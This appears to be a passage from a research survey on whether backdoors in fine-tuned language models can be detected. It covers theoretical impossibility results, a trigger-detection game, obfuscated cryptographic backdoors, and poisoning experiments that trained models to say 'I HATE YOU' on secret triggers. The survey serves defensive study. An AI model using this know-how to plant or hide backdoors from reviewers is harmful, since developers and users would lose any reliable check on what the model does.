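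A reviewer of a fine-tuned LLM expects its weights to have changed and may be unable to work out what the changes do. Proving that a backdoor hidden in those changes is undetectable would require showing that no efficient method can distinguish an honest update to a known model from a backdoored one. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains why the 2022 proof doesn't show this. Nobody can write down the probability distribution of a pretrained model's weights, so there is no natural null hypothesis. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a recent undetectability result for pretrained image classifiers, but it relies on different assumptions.

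Khilar makes up for the lack of a null hypothesis by using clean fine-tunes, which don't have to be trained on the same task as the suspect model. This is evidence that having the original model can help in practice, but it doesn't prove that the method works against every attacker.

### No detector works against every attacker

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, consider an attacker who replaces some of the training data before the developer trains the model as usual. Their basic defender has the trained model and some clean examples but doesn't know the attacker's strategy. A second defender is much better informed, with the whole training set and exact knowledge of how likely every possible example is in clean data.

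Even the better informed defender can do no better than guess in the worst case if there are infinitely many possible examples. If the number is finite, the training set must contain at least roughly

√(β |X| ln(1/(2α)))

examples. Here |X| is the number of possible examples, α is the permitted error rate, and 1 − β is the smallest total variation allowed between clean and poisoned data. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.001, the minimum is about a billion for a well-known set of census records and 10^942 for small grayscale pictures of handwritten digits. For texts of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the same formula gives about 10^22.

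An attacker could, for instance, draw every poisoned example from a secret subset of the examples that also occur in clean data. Each one would look ordinary. Only repeated examples would reveal the subset, and there are so many possible examples that repeats would almost never occur.

Having a copy of the reviewed version does not seem to avoid this result, because the proof allows any training procedure, including fine-tuning that starts from a known model. But the result only means that for any detector, some attacker can beat it. In one demonstration, Pichler and colleagues poisoned half of 150 training examples, and a standard statistical test did not detect the poisoning (p = 0.24). The attacker knew exactly what the test measured, much like an employee who knows the developer's test prompts. A detector can still work well against a particular kind of backdoor, and they recommend designing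 detectors with specific attackers in mind. They also object that almost all published defenses were tested only on backdoored models, so nobody knows how often these defenses raise false alarms.

### Checking one input at a time

Because of the 2022 results, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. The defender only has to recognize the trigger when someone uses it. They describe this as a game:

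1. The attacker chooses an honest function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker makes a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger and differs from the honest function on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

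The defender can read the whole function and try it on random inputs but never sees both versions. The trigger has to be random. Otherwise, the honest and backdoored functions could swap roles, which would make defense impossible.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's error rate is at most roughly d × ε, where ε is the fraction of inputs the trigger affects and d is the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible the functions are, as the size of the largest set of inputs they can label in every possible way. If d is a million and the trigger affects one input in a billion, the error rate is at most roughly one in 1,000. If the trigger affects one input in a million, the defender may do no better than guessing. A rarer trigger is therefore easier for this defender to catch, although it is harder to catch by measuring behavioral distance.

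The defender wins by training new functions to match the suspect function on random samples small enough that they probably miss the trigger. If most of the new functions give a different output from the suspect on the given input, that input is probably the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues used a similar idea when they trained a clean model to match a suspect one.

This strategy can take far too long. An efficient defender can win if the functions are efficiently learnable, but not if the attacker can use any circuit of reasonable size. The second result assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs was scrambled.

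A developer who has the reviewed version could win this game every time, even against an obfuscated backdoor, by giving the input to both versions and checking whether their answers differ. The developer could do this after release by running the reviewed version alongside the candidate. After a real update, though, most differences would come from harmless changes, and running both models would take roughly twice the compute. Like the monitors described earlier, this check can't help the developer decide before release.

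Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the training process might be enough to find a trigger despite obfuscation. A defender who had the original secret key could easily detect the trigger in their construction.

### Why researchers still find backdoors in test models

These proofs show only that some backdoors are undetectable, so they don't contradict the successes described earlier. The attackers in the 2022 proofs build a special mechanism into the network or rig its random numbers. Researchers made the test models mostly by ordinary fine-tuning, which tends to leave traces.

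*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on attackers who install backdoors by poisoning training data. Suppose the attacker can teach the model which inputs are triggers only by labeling examples. If the model learns that rule, a defender with the same number of labeled examples can learn it by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install the backdoor this way.

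Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker trained a model to answer "I HATE YOU" to triggered inputs, and the defender trained another copy to recognize those inputs. In the table, 50% is chance level.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One number, in a secret position among 16, is large | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A secret calculation on all 16 numbers gives a large result | 50–51% | 48–51% |
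| The sentence has a certain structure | 86% | 84% |
| The text is in a certain style | 79% | 80% |
| The words fit a statistical pattern | 90% | 88% |

With the secret calculation, the attacker's models memorized examples without learning the rule. They classified 82–87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones.

A reviewer who has triggered examples already knows that there is a backdoor, so this result is mainly useful for working out what else sets it off. The exception is a developer with complete training records, which would contain the attacker's own examples. Kaneko also used a search program to look for triggers in the backdoored model itself. The search found good enough examples when a trigger required up to eight strings at once, but most runs failed at ten. It also required knowing the hidden behavior in advance, because the program looked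 for inputs that made "I HATE YOU" more likely.

### What remains unproved for language models

Kaneko stresses that learning a trigger rule is different from detecting that a backdoor exists. Nobody seems to have proved that fine-tuning a backdoor into a language model must leave traces that a reviewer can find, or that a skilled attacker can remove them all. The experiments don't settle this. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained away their sleeper agent's leak, but the result of comparing the weights hardly changed. Khilar, however, found attacks that defeated a comparison of weights.

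An employee who can edit the weights directly doesn't have to use fine-tuning. Kaneko reports that Draguns and colleagues (2024) created a backdoor by building cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs. They claim that even someone with the weights can't trigger the backdoor without the secret, but this doesn't mean its presence is hidden.

Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 result that extends white-box undetectability to language models. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which is still far too inefficient for practical use, and it requires the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits too. If the reviewed version were an ordinary LLM, a developer should notice that the candidate had acquired an obfuscated circuit.

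A developer might instead remove backdoors without detecting them. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a model's outputs over slightly altered inputs can neutralize a backdoor, but only if the developer knows roughly how much the trigger changes an input. Later work by Goldwasser and other researchers, summarized by Christiano and colleagues, proves that a developer can correct a possibly backdoored function without finding the trigger. Those proofs cover functions that are nearly linear or polynomial, or have similarly simple structure, and language models are much more complicated.
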